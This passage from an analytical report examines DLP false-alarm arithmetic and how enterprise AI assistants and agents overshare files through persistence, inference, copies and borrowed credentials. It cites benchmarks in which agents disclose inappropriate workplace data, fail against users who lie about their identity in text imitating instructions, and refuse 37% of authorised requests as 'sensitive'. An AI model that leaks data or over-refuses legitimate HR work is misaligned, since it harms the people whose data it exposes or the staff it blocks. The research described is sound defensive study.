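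| Share of files that are sensitive | Sensitive files found | Sensitive files missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 492,000 | 8,000 | 2,300 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 98,400 | 1,600 | 4,140 | 4% |
| 1% | 9,840 | 160 | 4,554 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 984 | 16 | 4,595 | 82% |

The detector has the same error rates in every row. When fewer than 10% of files are sensitive, the number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the files are harmless. But there are fewer real secrets to find, so a larger share of the alarms are false.

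If 1% of files are sensitive, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.11% to keep false alarms below 10% of alerts. That is a quarter of the rate in this test. If 0.1% of files are sensitive, it needs a rate of about 0.011%.

The same arithmetic applies to vendors' counts of exposed files. In the healthcare organisations it scanned in 2021, Varonis flagged about 0.3% of the open files as sensitive. Its false positive rate can't have been much higher than 0.3%, or it would have flagged more files. But even a rate of 0.15% would mean that about half of the flagged files were harmless.

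A company can reduce the share of false alarms by scanning only the places where it expects sensitive files. If 20% of the files on an HR site are sensitive, about 2% of this classifier's alarms there would be false. But these scans could miss a forgotten payroll folder stored somewhere else.

### Were the test documents realistic?

In *Automated Big Text Security Classification*, Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues (2016) objected that Hart's study and three others had used artificial "sensitive" documents made from public sources such as articles, tweets and forums. They questioned whether the results would carry over to real secrets. The objection is fair for the Google collection, which consisted entirely of published blog posts, but not for the DynCorp and Transcendental Meditation collections, which were real leaks, although 23 documents is a small sample.

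A harder problem for assistants is that the test treated public documents as the harmless ones. Hart and colleagues compared private documents with public ones because they wanted to stop secrets from leaving the organisation. Canteen menus and holiday rotas are neither public nor secret, and such files may make up much of a company's storage. A classifier that has learned to separate internal text from published text might flag them all. The researchers listed DLP within an organisation as an open question, along with how well their method would work in deployment and whether it would recognise the first documents of a new project.

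Alzhrani and colleagues tested their own method on US diplomatic cables, which officials had classified paragraph by paragraph. They argued that a label on a whole document keeps people from its harmless parts. Paragraph labels would also suit assistants, which retrieve short passages. But about 73% of the documents in their collection were Confidential or Secret, so it resembled a company's files even less than Hart's collection did.

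The newer benchmark by Zainab and colleagues also used real cables, and its error rates were much higher than Hart's. Its best single model missed about 13% of the sensitive cables and, judging by its overall accuracy, wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. In a company with a million files, 1% of them sensitive, those rates would produce about 79,000 false alarms, and 90% of all alarms would be false. These results are probably a better guide than 0.46% to how a general-purpose classifier would perform, though diplomatic cables are an odd substitute for company files.

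### From blocking to monitoring

DLP software can block an action or merely record it. In 2008 Paul Proctor, an analyst at Gartner, told Prince that some organisations refused to use blocking because they could not tune the software to reduce false positives enough, and that others feared employees would revolt if it blocked them. Roop estimated at the time that only about 10% of the world's 2,000 largest companies had installed DLP.

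Monitoring avoids a backlash but produces alarms that someone has to review. If 1% of files are sensitive, a scan of a million files would produce 14,394 alarms at Hart's error rates. At five minutes each, one person would need about 30 working weeks to read them.

Customers were still complaining about false alarms 15 years later. Cloud Security Alliance's *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023) reports a survey with 2,673 responses from IT and security professionals. When asked about challenges with DLP, 29% said it was difficult to manage and 19% said it produced too many false positives. The announcement's figures for four challenges total 81%, so respondents may have had to choose only one. If so, more than 19% could have had trouble with false alarms. Netskope, which sells a competing kind of DLP, sponsored the survey, though the Alliance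 says sponsors have no added influence on the content.

The most striking figures come from a company that wants to replace its customers' existing DLP software. In 2025 Cyberhaven's *The DLP Disconnect* reported on a survey of 300 information security leaders, who put the share of false alarms at 51% on average. Some had turned the software off where it caused trouble:

- 44% for archive files, such as zip files
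- 39% for the marketing department
- 34% for the HR department
- 32% for the finance department

Companies keep most of their salary data in HR and finance. Cyberhaven asked about "legacy" products throughout, and its report ends by offering a demonstration, so it had a strong incentive to make the old software look bad.

The 51% is an average of respondents' estimates, not a count of alarms, but it is plausible. Hart's error rates would produce it if about one document in 220 were sensitive. Some respondents may also have counted alarms as false when the software correctly identified sensitive content but the employee was allowed to send it, such as a payroll file sent to the company's accountants.

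Enterprise Strategy Group, an independent firm that sells research to the industry, describes the same problem. Its analysts Thiemann, Marsh and Lundell (2025) write in *Organizations Struggle to Manage Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Alert Noise* that security teams often lack the time to review all their alerts or the context to resolve them quickly.

This record shows that false alarms led some organisations to stop blocking or never start. It doesn't show how common that was, because neither the Alliance's announcement nor Cyberhaven's report gives the share of organisations that block.

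Microsoft took the same cautious approach with Copilot. It created a default DLP policy that checks employees' prompts for more than 80 kinds of number and code, including credit card numbers and Thai identity numbers. According to Microsoft's documentation, the policy starts in simulation mode, so it raises alerts but doesn't block prompts unless an administrator changes the setting. Microsoft also advises removing from the policy any data types the organisation doesn't need, to reduce false positives.

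### Checking the question, the files or the answer

When an employee uses an AI assistant, DLP software can check the question, the files the assistant retrieves or the answer it writes. A false alarm causes a different problem in each place.

Checking prompts for sensitive data mainly protects what employees type in. Copilot's rule for prompts can block the answer or only keep the prompt out of web searches. Microsoft gives the example of a company that doesn't want employees to put Canadian addresses into prompts. If the rule blocks an answer because it mistakes something harmless for an address, the employee sees the refusal at once and can rephrase. If it only stops the web search, the employee may lose very little. Microsoft has announced the general release of these checks for all users of Copilot and Copilot Chat.

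*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* describes a gentler alternative at a payments company, whose employees reach outside AI models through a central gateway. As *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) explains, patterns and a trained model look for sensitive data before a request leaves the company. The gateway can then do one of three things, depending on the use:

- block the request
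- mask or remove the sensitive data
- replace each sensitive value with a realistic substitute and put the original back in the response

Masking can spoil the task, because a model can't apply an age limit to a date of birth it can't see. Using a substitute value does less harm after a false positive, since the employee still gets the original value in the answer. Substitution protects the company's data from the AI supplier, but it doesn't protect the people in the payroll spreadsheet from a colleague, because the gateway would restore their real salaries before showing the answer.

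Checks on retrieved files are the most relevant to oversharing. Copilot's rule for labelled files is one such check, though it is based on a file's label, not its content. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. Changes to the rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

A false alarm on a retrieved file is harder to notice than one on a question. If the software wrongly blocks the current travel policy, the assistant may answer from last year's, and the employee has little reason to doubt it. The error also affects everyone who asks about travel, whereas a false alarm on an outgoing email delays one message. People will notice a wrong label if they have the file open in Word, because Copilot's features stop working there.

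The risk grows with the number of files in each answer. If an assistant draws on ten harmless files and the detector wrongly blocks each with a probability of 0.46%, the chance of losing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0046)¹⁰ ≈ 4.5%.

This assumes that the errors are independent. Such errors will matter more under the planned control for Cowork reported by Windows Forum, because it relies on Microsoft's earlier classification of unlabelled files and emails.

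Since November 2026, companies have been able to add their own compliance link to the message shown when DLP blocks Copilot from using content (Redmond, 2026, *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*). Employees could use such a link to report false alarms, which would help the company find its mislabelled files.

Checking the assistant's answers covers only what somebody is about to read, so there is much less to check. Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions a week and one answer in 1,000 contains something sensitive. With Hart's error rates, the detector would catch nearly all ten of those answers and raise about 46 false alarms. Although 82% of the alarms would be false, one person could review all 56. But the assistant rewords its sources, so fingerprints may no longer match, and exact data matching fails if the assistant rounds a salary from £48,213 to "about £48,000". Hart's error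 rates also come from longer documents and may not hold for short answers. Microsoft's documentation lists no condition that checks the text of Copilot's answer.

None of these content checks can determine whether the person asking should have the information. If a payroll manager asks for the salaries in grade 7, a perfect detector will find sensitive data in the answer, but blocking the answer will be a mistake. Sensitive content in an email to an outside address is a fairly good sign that something is wrong, but inside the company, people in HR and finance use such content every day.

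### The Copilot fault of early 2026

DLP rules can also fail when the label is correct. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had summarised emails labelled confidential despite such rules, as The Register reported and John later recalled. In its notice of 3 February (CW1226324), quoted in Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February, so the problem lasted at least 20 days for some customers.

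Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft's statement that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". This is true of the access controls, since people saw summaries of their own mail, but it overstates how well the DLP policies worked, because Copilot did not apply them even though administrators had set them correctly.

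Some press coverage overstated the exposure. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that Copilot had summarised emails without users' permission. It also suggested that the two folders held whole conversations, including messages from other people, but those people had already sent their messages to the user. The fault also seems to have affected the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which posted the notice on a support page for staff. According to GMX, the NHS told BBC News that the emails stayed with the people who had written them and that no patient information had been exposed.

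A classifier with a false negative rate of 1.6% misses scattered documents, whereas this fault could affect any labelled email in two folders, and no test of a classifier would have predicted it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros wondered how Microsoft had tested the software, since confidential emails end up in Sent Items.

The same article describes a test that any company could repeat. Its author labelled a message about an invented "Project Bunny" Confidential, sent it and asked Copilot Chat about the project. The fix had already arrived, so Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. A company running this test daily in each type of folder would probably have noticed the fault before Microsoft announced it.

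### Do language models change the arithmetic?

A language model can use context that pattern matching misses. Dobrovolskyi, an independent researcher, built a detector called TorchSight by fine-tuning the open model Qwen 3.5 27B on 78,358 examples, more than half of them from GPT-4. The main test used 1,000 generated documents in seven categories. Of these, 250 were harmless, including some designed to look suspicious.

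TorchSight put 95.0% of the documents in the right category. For oversharing, telling sensitive documents from harmless ones matters more than choosing the exact category. TorchSight wrongly flagged five of the 250 harmless documents (2.0%), and its published scores imply that it labelled seven of the other 750 as harmless (0.9%).

Dobrovolskyi also gave the same instructions to four commercial models. The table applies each detector's false positive rate to a million files, assuming 1% are sensitive. The test of Hart's classifier was different and probably easier.

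| Detector | Harmless documents wrongly flagged | False alarms per million files |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier by Hart and colleagues | 0.46% | 4,554 |
| TorchSight | 2.0% | 19,800 |
| 48 patterns | 12.8% | 126,720 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.4% | 221,760 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.2% | 328,680 |
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 483,120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 625,680 |

TorchSight would find about 9,900 of the 10,000 sensitive files, but two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If only 0.1% of the files were sensitive, 95% of its alarms would be false.

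The commercial models would probably do better than this in practice. Nobody had adapted the instructions to them, and all four date from 2025. Their makers have since released much stronger models. Dobrovolskyi also tested three of the four on 80 real, harmless publications from NIST, the US standards agency, where they raised false alarms less often. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 11% of the publications, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% and Claude Sonnet 4 7.5%. TorchSight got all 80 right, but it had trained on other NIST publications. Even at 7.5%, a scan of a million files would produce about 74,000 false alarms.

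Language models miss fewer sensitive documents than patterns do. In the main test, TorchSight detected all 100 confidential documents, while the 48 patterns detected none. A model that reads the whole table might also recognise the payroll manager's spreadsheet as sensitive.

TorchSight did less well on some of the more realistic material. It was right about 83.8% of 80 real Enron emails, slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4. Two reviewers also relabelled 200 documents from both tests without seeing the original labels, then settled the disputed cases. Against the new labels, TorchSight was 90.8% accurate on the 195 clear documents.

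TorchSight took 4.4 seconds per document, so checking ten retrieved files while an employee waits would take 44 seconds. A company using such a detector would therefore have to classify its files in advance. One machine would need about 51 days to classify a million files, while pattern matching would take a little over three minutes for the same files. TorchSight also reads only the first 6,000 characters of a file, so it would miss a salary table in an appendix after that point.

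If data loss prevention checked ten harmless files for an answer, a false positive rate of 2.0% would create an 18% chance of wrongly excluding at least one. With Claude Opus 4's false positive rate in the main test, the chance would be 92%.

A test with 250 harmless documents is also too small to settle whether a detector is good enough. Five errors in 250 are compatible with a true false positive rate from about 0.9% to 4.6%. A company that wants no more than one in ten alerts to be false, and expects 1% of its files to be sensitive, needs a false positive rate of about 0.11%. To be reasonably sure of that, it would have to run the detector on about 2,700 of its own harmless files without a false alarm.

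## Where does the comparison with search break down?

Most of the record comes from search engines, recommendation pages and content scanners. Assistants and agents take less effort to use than a search engine. They also combine files and write new ones, and they can decline to answer. Some use another person's access. Depending on the difference, the old record may understate the risk, overstate it or be irrelevant to it.

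### Effort

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told John in December 2026 that permission systems rested on an assumption that "enough friction" would deter overly curious people. He said agents "don't get frustrated or tired".

Bargury's argument isn't quite right about how permissions work, because an access control list either lets someone open a file or doesn't, however hard that person tries. It better describes the organisations that relied on files being hard to find.

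Search had already made overshared files much easier to find, as Vivísimo's white paper warned. But a searcher still had to suspect that a file existed, pick words that matched it and open the results one at a time. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* points out that a Copilot user can ask an ordinary work question and get content from an overshared site. Delve had also shown people files they weren't looking for, but mainly recent ones.

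An agent adds persistence. Suppose that someone who doesn't know about the payroll spreadsheet has a 2% chance of hitting on it with any one query. An employee who gives up after five queries has a chance of

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

If each query has an independent 2% chance of returning overshared pay data, an agent that runs 100 queries has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of finding some. The real increase would be smaller, because an agent's later queries tend to resemble its earlier ones. The agent also needs a task related to pay.

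Experience with enterprise search is therefore still a fair guide to which files are exposed, since they are mostly the same files, but it underestimates how soon somebody will find them. Ten years without a known incident on a search engine are weak evidence that the first year with an agent will be safe. Rules against snooping are also less effective, because an employee can come across colleagues' salaries without looking for them.

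Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery hides a site's files without changing their permissions, which in effect restores some friction. If Bargury is right about persistence, this will work less well against agents than against people. An agent that can open a site and search inside it might still find the spreadsheet.

### Combination

An assistant can also work out something that no single file contains. Suppose a company secretly plans to close its Bristol office. A team leader in another city has permission to open three records:

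- a travel booking that takes the head of HR to Bristol on 9 March
- a reservation of the largest room in the Bristol office that morning, for all 40 staff
- a draft budget in which the rent for Bristol stops in June

Each record has an innocent explanation. The head of HR may be interviewing someone, the room may be for a training course, and the Bristol office may be moving to a cheaper building. The permissions are reasonable too, because team leaders use all three records to plan their work. But when this team leader asks whether to schedule a joint project with Bristol for the autumn, the assistant finds the three records and replies that the office seems to be closing.

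Some invented numbers show how quickly such clues add up. Say that one office in 100 closes in a given year, so the odds of a closure are 1 to 99. The travel booking is five times as likely if the office is closing as if it isn't, the room reservation four times and the budget line 20 times. If the clues are otherwise independent, the odds become

(1 × 5 × 4 × 20) : 99 = 400 : 99,

which is a probability of about 80%. The budget alone would give 17%, and the other two records 5% and 4%.

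When an assistant draws a conclusion from three separate records, no access control list covers that conclusion. Anyone who can open all three records can reach it, but nobody chose that group. Hiding any one of the records would weaken the inference, but it would also take the record away from people who need it. A permissions report doesn't help because it lists files one by one, and a company with 1,000 files has about 166 million different sets of three.

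This problem is much older than assistants. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), a paper on what public information reveals about people and organisations, connects it to database research and to "mosaic theory", which describes how harmless releases can combine into a harmful one. In the paper's example from 1951, most of a classified order of battle (a list of military units and how they are organised) was reproduced from public sources alone. People with a search engine could do the same with company files, but they had to collect the pieces and notice the connection themselves. An assistant routinely gives passages from several files to a model that is good at connecting them.

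Filtering the files more carefully doesn't solve this. As Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar warned in *ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025), harmless snippets can accumulate until a model pieces together something that nobody gave it in full. A follow-up, *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* by Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), proves that some of this inference is unavoidable. If a secret has G possible values and someone guesses it correctly with probability p, that person's advantage over random guessing is

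(p − 1/G) / (1 − 1/G).

The advantage is 0 for random guesses and 1 for certainty. Suppose a company has four salary bands, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and someone who knows only colleagues' job titles can guess the right band 70% of the time. The advantage is (0.7 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.6. As long as job titles are visible, an assistant can't lower the advantage by refusing every question about pay.

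The same thing can happen across several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) describes a test in which each agent holds only part of a table. One agent might match customer numbers to names, and another the same numbers to products. Whoever questions both can learn what a named person bought, although neither agent has that information.

The search record is little help in predicting how often AI assistants will reach embarrassing conclusions. Gillies looked for embarrassing documents and Varonis counted exposed files, but neither method could have found such a conclusion. The newer papers rely on theory and constructed tests, so they don't show how often assistants reach these conclusions in real companies.

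### Copies

Opening a search result leaves the file in its folder with its permissions, but asking an agent for a report on that file creates a second file with much of the same content. The new file takes its permissions from wherever the person saves it. Suppose a payroll manager asks for a summary of a salary file that only three people can open, then saves the summary in the department's shared folder. The whole department can now read the summary, even though the salary file is still restricted.

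Files that Copilot creates can inherit the sensitivity label of their source content. According to Microsoft, Word, PowerPoint and Outlook content created by Cowork also inherits the label, along with any protection it carries, such as encryption. The user can replace the inherited label, or remove it if the organisation doesn't make labels mandatory. Cowork can also create PDFs and images, but the documentation on inheritance doesn't cover them.

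In Copilot, an inherited label replaces a lower-priority label, even one chosen by hand, but never a higher-priority one. Microsoft also lists several kinds of content whose protection Copilot doesn't pass on. The table lists these along with a limit from the Cowork documentation.

| Source of the content | What happens to its protection |
|---|---|
| Labelled file | New content generally inherits the label |
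| Unlabelled item in a labelled site or team | The site's or team's label does not carry over |
| Teams chat covered by a label | Copilot does not recognise the label |
| Outside data that reaches Copilot Chat through a connector | Copilot Chat does not recognise its labels or encryption |
| Encrypted file whose author chose who may use it | No inheritance, but the user can't put the text into the new file |
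| File encrypted without a label | The new file gets no automatic protection |

A company could easily overlook the case in the second row. An administrator who labels the HR site "Confidential" may assume that the label covers everything in it, but a summary of an unlabelled file from that site inherits no label.

Answers in the chat window are another gap in labelling. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* explains that labels don't apply directly to prompts or responses, and that apps differ in how they label output. If an employee pastes an answer into a message, the recipient may have no sign of where it came from.

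Companies that build their own agents have to decide whether an agent's output should inherit the sensitivity label of its source. Microsoft's guidance uses the example of a summary of a "Highly Confidential" document, and warns that without a stated rule, each development team will decide for itself. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* tells administrators to check that agents' output inherits the most restrictive label.

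Employees have always copied text by hand, but agents do it faster, and the copies remain after the company corrects permissions on the original. Suppose an agent saves a salary summary in a team folder on Monday, and on Tuesday the company removes "everyone" from the payroll folder. The payroll spreadsheet disappears from search results once the index updates, but the summary keeps its own permissions and can turn up in later searches. Anyone relying on earlier search rollouts would underestimate this risk, because they would expect correcting the original file's permissions to be enough.

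An agent's use of a file is easier to trace than a person's copying and pasting. Microsoft's audit log records which Microsoft 365 files an interaction used, what labels they had and when Cowork created a new file. After correcting the payroll folder's permissions, an administrator could look up the conversations that used the spreadsheet and try to trace the summaries.

### Identity

Security trimming relies on the permissions of the person asking, but some agents use somebody else's. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the person who builds one (the "maker") can use their own credentials to connect it to other services. When colleagues use the agent, its requests to those services run under the maker's account. Microsoft warns that this "could lead to oversharing", because a user might retrieve information that only the maker is allowed to see.

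Suppose the payroll folder has perfect permissions and only the payroll manager and three department heads can open it. The payroll manager builds an agent to answer questions about pay policy, connects it to the folder with personal credentials and shares it with all staff. Any employee can now ask it for a colleague's salary. In the notation of the first section, the people who can reach the spreadsheet are no longer D ∪ I ∪ G ∪ L but

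D ∪ I ∪ G ∪ L ∪ A,

where A is everyone who may use an agent that can read the file. The folder's access control list doesn't show A. A report on the folder's permissions would therefore find nothing wrong.

A search engine's crawler also has broad access, but the engine filters the results for each user. An agent that runs with its maker's credentials has no such filter unless somebody adds one.

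Copilot Studio by default lets agents use either their makers' credentials or their users', but companies can block the makers' credentials with a setting. A notice reposted by itelio gave 25 August 2026 as the setting's general release date and said it would be off by default. Turning it on requires every user to sign in with their own account. Microsoft warns that scheduled and background agents will then fail, because no user is there to sign in.

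Other companies treat an agent's separate access as a feature. *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions*, a help page for the workplace software Notion, gives the example of BudgetBot, an agent that a finance team sets up with access to its private pages. Department leads who can't open those pages can ask BudgetBot about spending and get anything from a short summary to the full text of a document. If the finance team removes someone from a page, that person may still be able to see its contents through the agent.

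Sharing through BudgetBot is deliberate, and it may be safer than opening the finance team's pages to every department lead. New Notion agents also start without access to the whole workspace, and only workspace owners can create agents unless they change the setting. Agents appear in a page's share menu just as people do, so A is at least visible there. But whoever shares an agent has to remember everything it can read, and much of the oversharing in the search record began when people forgot what a group or folder contained.

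An agent may use different people's permissions depending on where someone uses it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that agents in ChatGPT can use the asking user's connection if the connected app supports it. In Slack, the same agents generally use a shared connection or the builder's, because Slack can't pause a task while each user signs in. Administrators can limit who may publish agents with shared connections.

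An agent can also expose information by answering where people without permission can see the reply. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which replies in Teams channels, checks the permissions of the person who asked but not those of everyone else in the channel. Microsoft says the agent warns the person asking about this risk, and that administrators can switch it off. Data loss prevention rules can't stop the agent from summarising labelled files.

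More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use agents built with tools that require little or no programming, according to Microsoft data that John cites. The figure doesn't show how many of those agents use their makers' credentials. For any company with agents that do, the search record understates the risk, because it suggests that correct file permissions leave little to fear from colleagues' questions. Outsiders have also manipulated assistants into sending company data out, a risk with little precedent in search.

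### A model's own judgement

A search engine lists every match the user has permission to open. An AI model could read a payroll spreadsheet among those matches, infer that the user probably shouldn't see it, and not quote it. If models did this reliably, the record of earlier search rollouts would overpredict oversharing by AI assistants.

*ACCESS DENIED INC* was one of the first tests of this ability. Fazlija and colleagues created a fictional company of 45,233 employees by adding names, salaries, departments and supervisors to a public dataset. The access rules were simple: employees could see all of their own data, and only their supervisor and HR staff could see any of it besides them. Each prompt contained the rules, a question, the record it concerned and the records of five other employees. The model had to reply with only the requested fact or a fixed refusal sentence.

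Seven models each answered 10,500 questions. In one scenario, users also lied about who they were, in text that imitated the format of the model's instructions. The 2026 follow-up by Fazlija and colleagues repeated the test with a new set of fictional employees and newer, mostly small models. The table shows some results from both.

| Model | Permitted requests handled correctly | Forbidden requests handled correctly | Lying users handled correctly |
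|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 (2025 test) | 95.5% | 65.5% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o (2025 test) | 83.9% | 57.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2025 test) | 97.5% | 24.1% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 nano (2026 test) | 98.8% | 50.6% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-8B (2026 test) | 96.0% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training (2026 test) | 97.3% | 56.7% | 33.9% |

A program that handed over every requested fact would average 50%, because it would get all the permitted requests right and all the forbidden ones wrong. Llama 3.3 averaged 61%, only 11 points more. Extra training on about 31,000 correct answers from the first study made Qwen3-8B far better at refusing, but its score on a separate test of general reasoning fell from 76.9% to 67.6%.

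This test is harder than the payroll case because the prompts included records that security trimming would have removed, but easier because the model was given the correct rules. The only written rule for the payroll folder is an access control list that grants access to "everyone", and nothing available to the model indicates that this is a mistake.

In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models without such rules. They wrote 125 workplace scenarios in which an agent gathers material for a user and sends a message to someone else, such as a manager, a colleague or a customer. The material includes items the recipient needs and items that would be inappropriate to pass on. The models disclosed at least one inappropriate item in 15.8% to 50.9% of the scenarios, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1, which did so least often, also left out almost half of what the recipient needed.

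GPT-5 shared 93% of the necessary items but disclosed something inappropriate in 27.8% of the scenarios. The disclosure rate nearly doubled when users listed sources for it to consult without removing the sensitive ones. An instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered the disclosure rate to 21.3%, but GPT-5 then shared only 81% of the necessary items. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones leaked more.

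A language model created much of the test material and graded the results, although its grades agreed with people's 83% to 91% of the time. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has little to gain from showing that workplace agents leak information.

Models can also be too cautious. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models pairs of nearly identical requests, one authorised and one not. Even when the prompt stated who had written each document and what the user was allowed to do, the models got both requests right in only 49% of the pairs. They failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive, for example "this is HR data". An assistant that refuses for that reason would be hard for people in HR to use.

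The tests cover models up to the spring of 2026. Stronger models have since come out and may make better access decisions, but Thornton and colleagues argue that models shouldn't make those decisions at all. In their design, the program that checks access ignores the wording of the request, so rephrasing a request can't widen access, and the model "cannot disclose a record it was never given". The models they tested erred in different directions, so a company that leaves access decisions to a model changes its privacy policy whenever it changes models.

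This is a strong argument against using a model in place of security trimming, and Fazlija and colleagues agree that a model's discretion should only supplement access controls. But in the payroll case, the written policy itself is wrong, so the program would pass the spreadsheet to the model. Only the model's discretion might then keep the salaries out of the answer.

It would still be weak protection against anyone who tries more than once. If a model refuses 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

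1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Removing "everyone" from the folder's access control list stops all ten attempts, and the payroll staff can carry on asking about pay.
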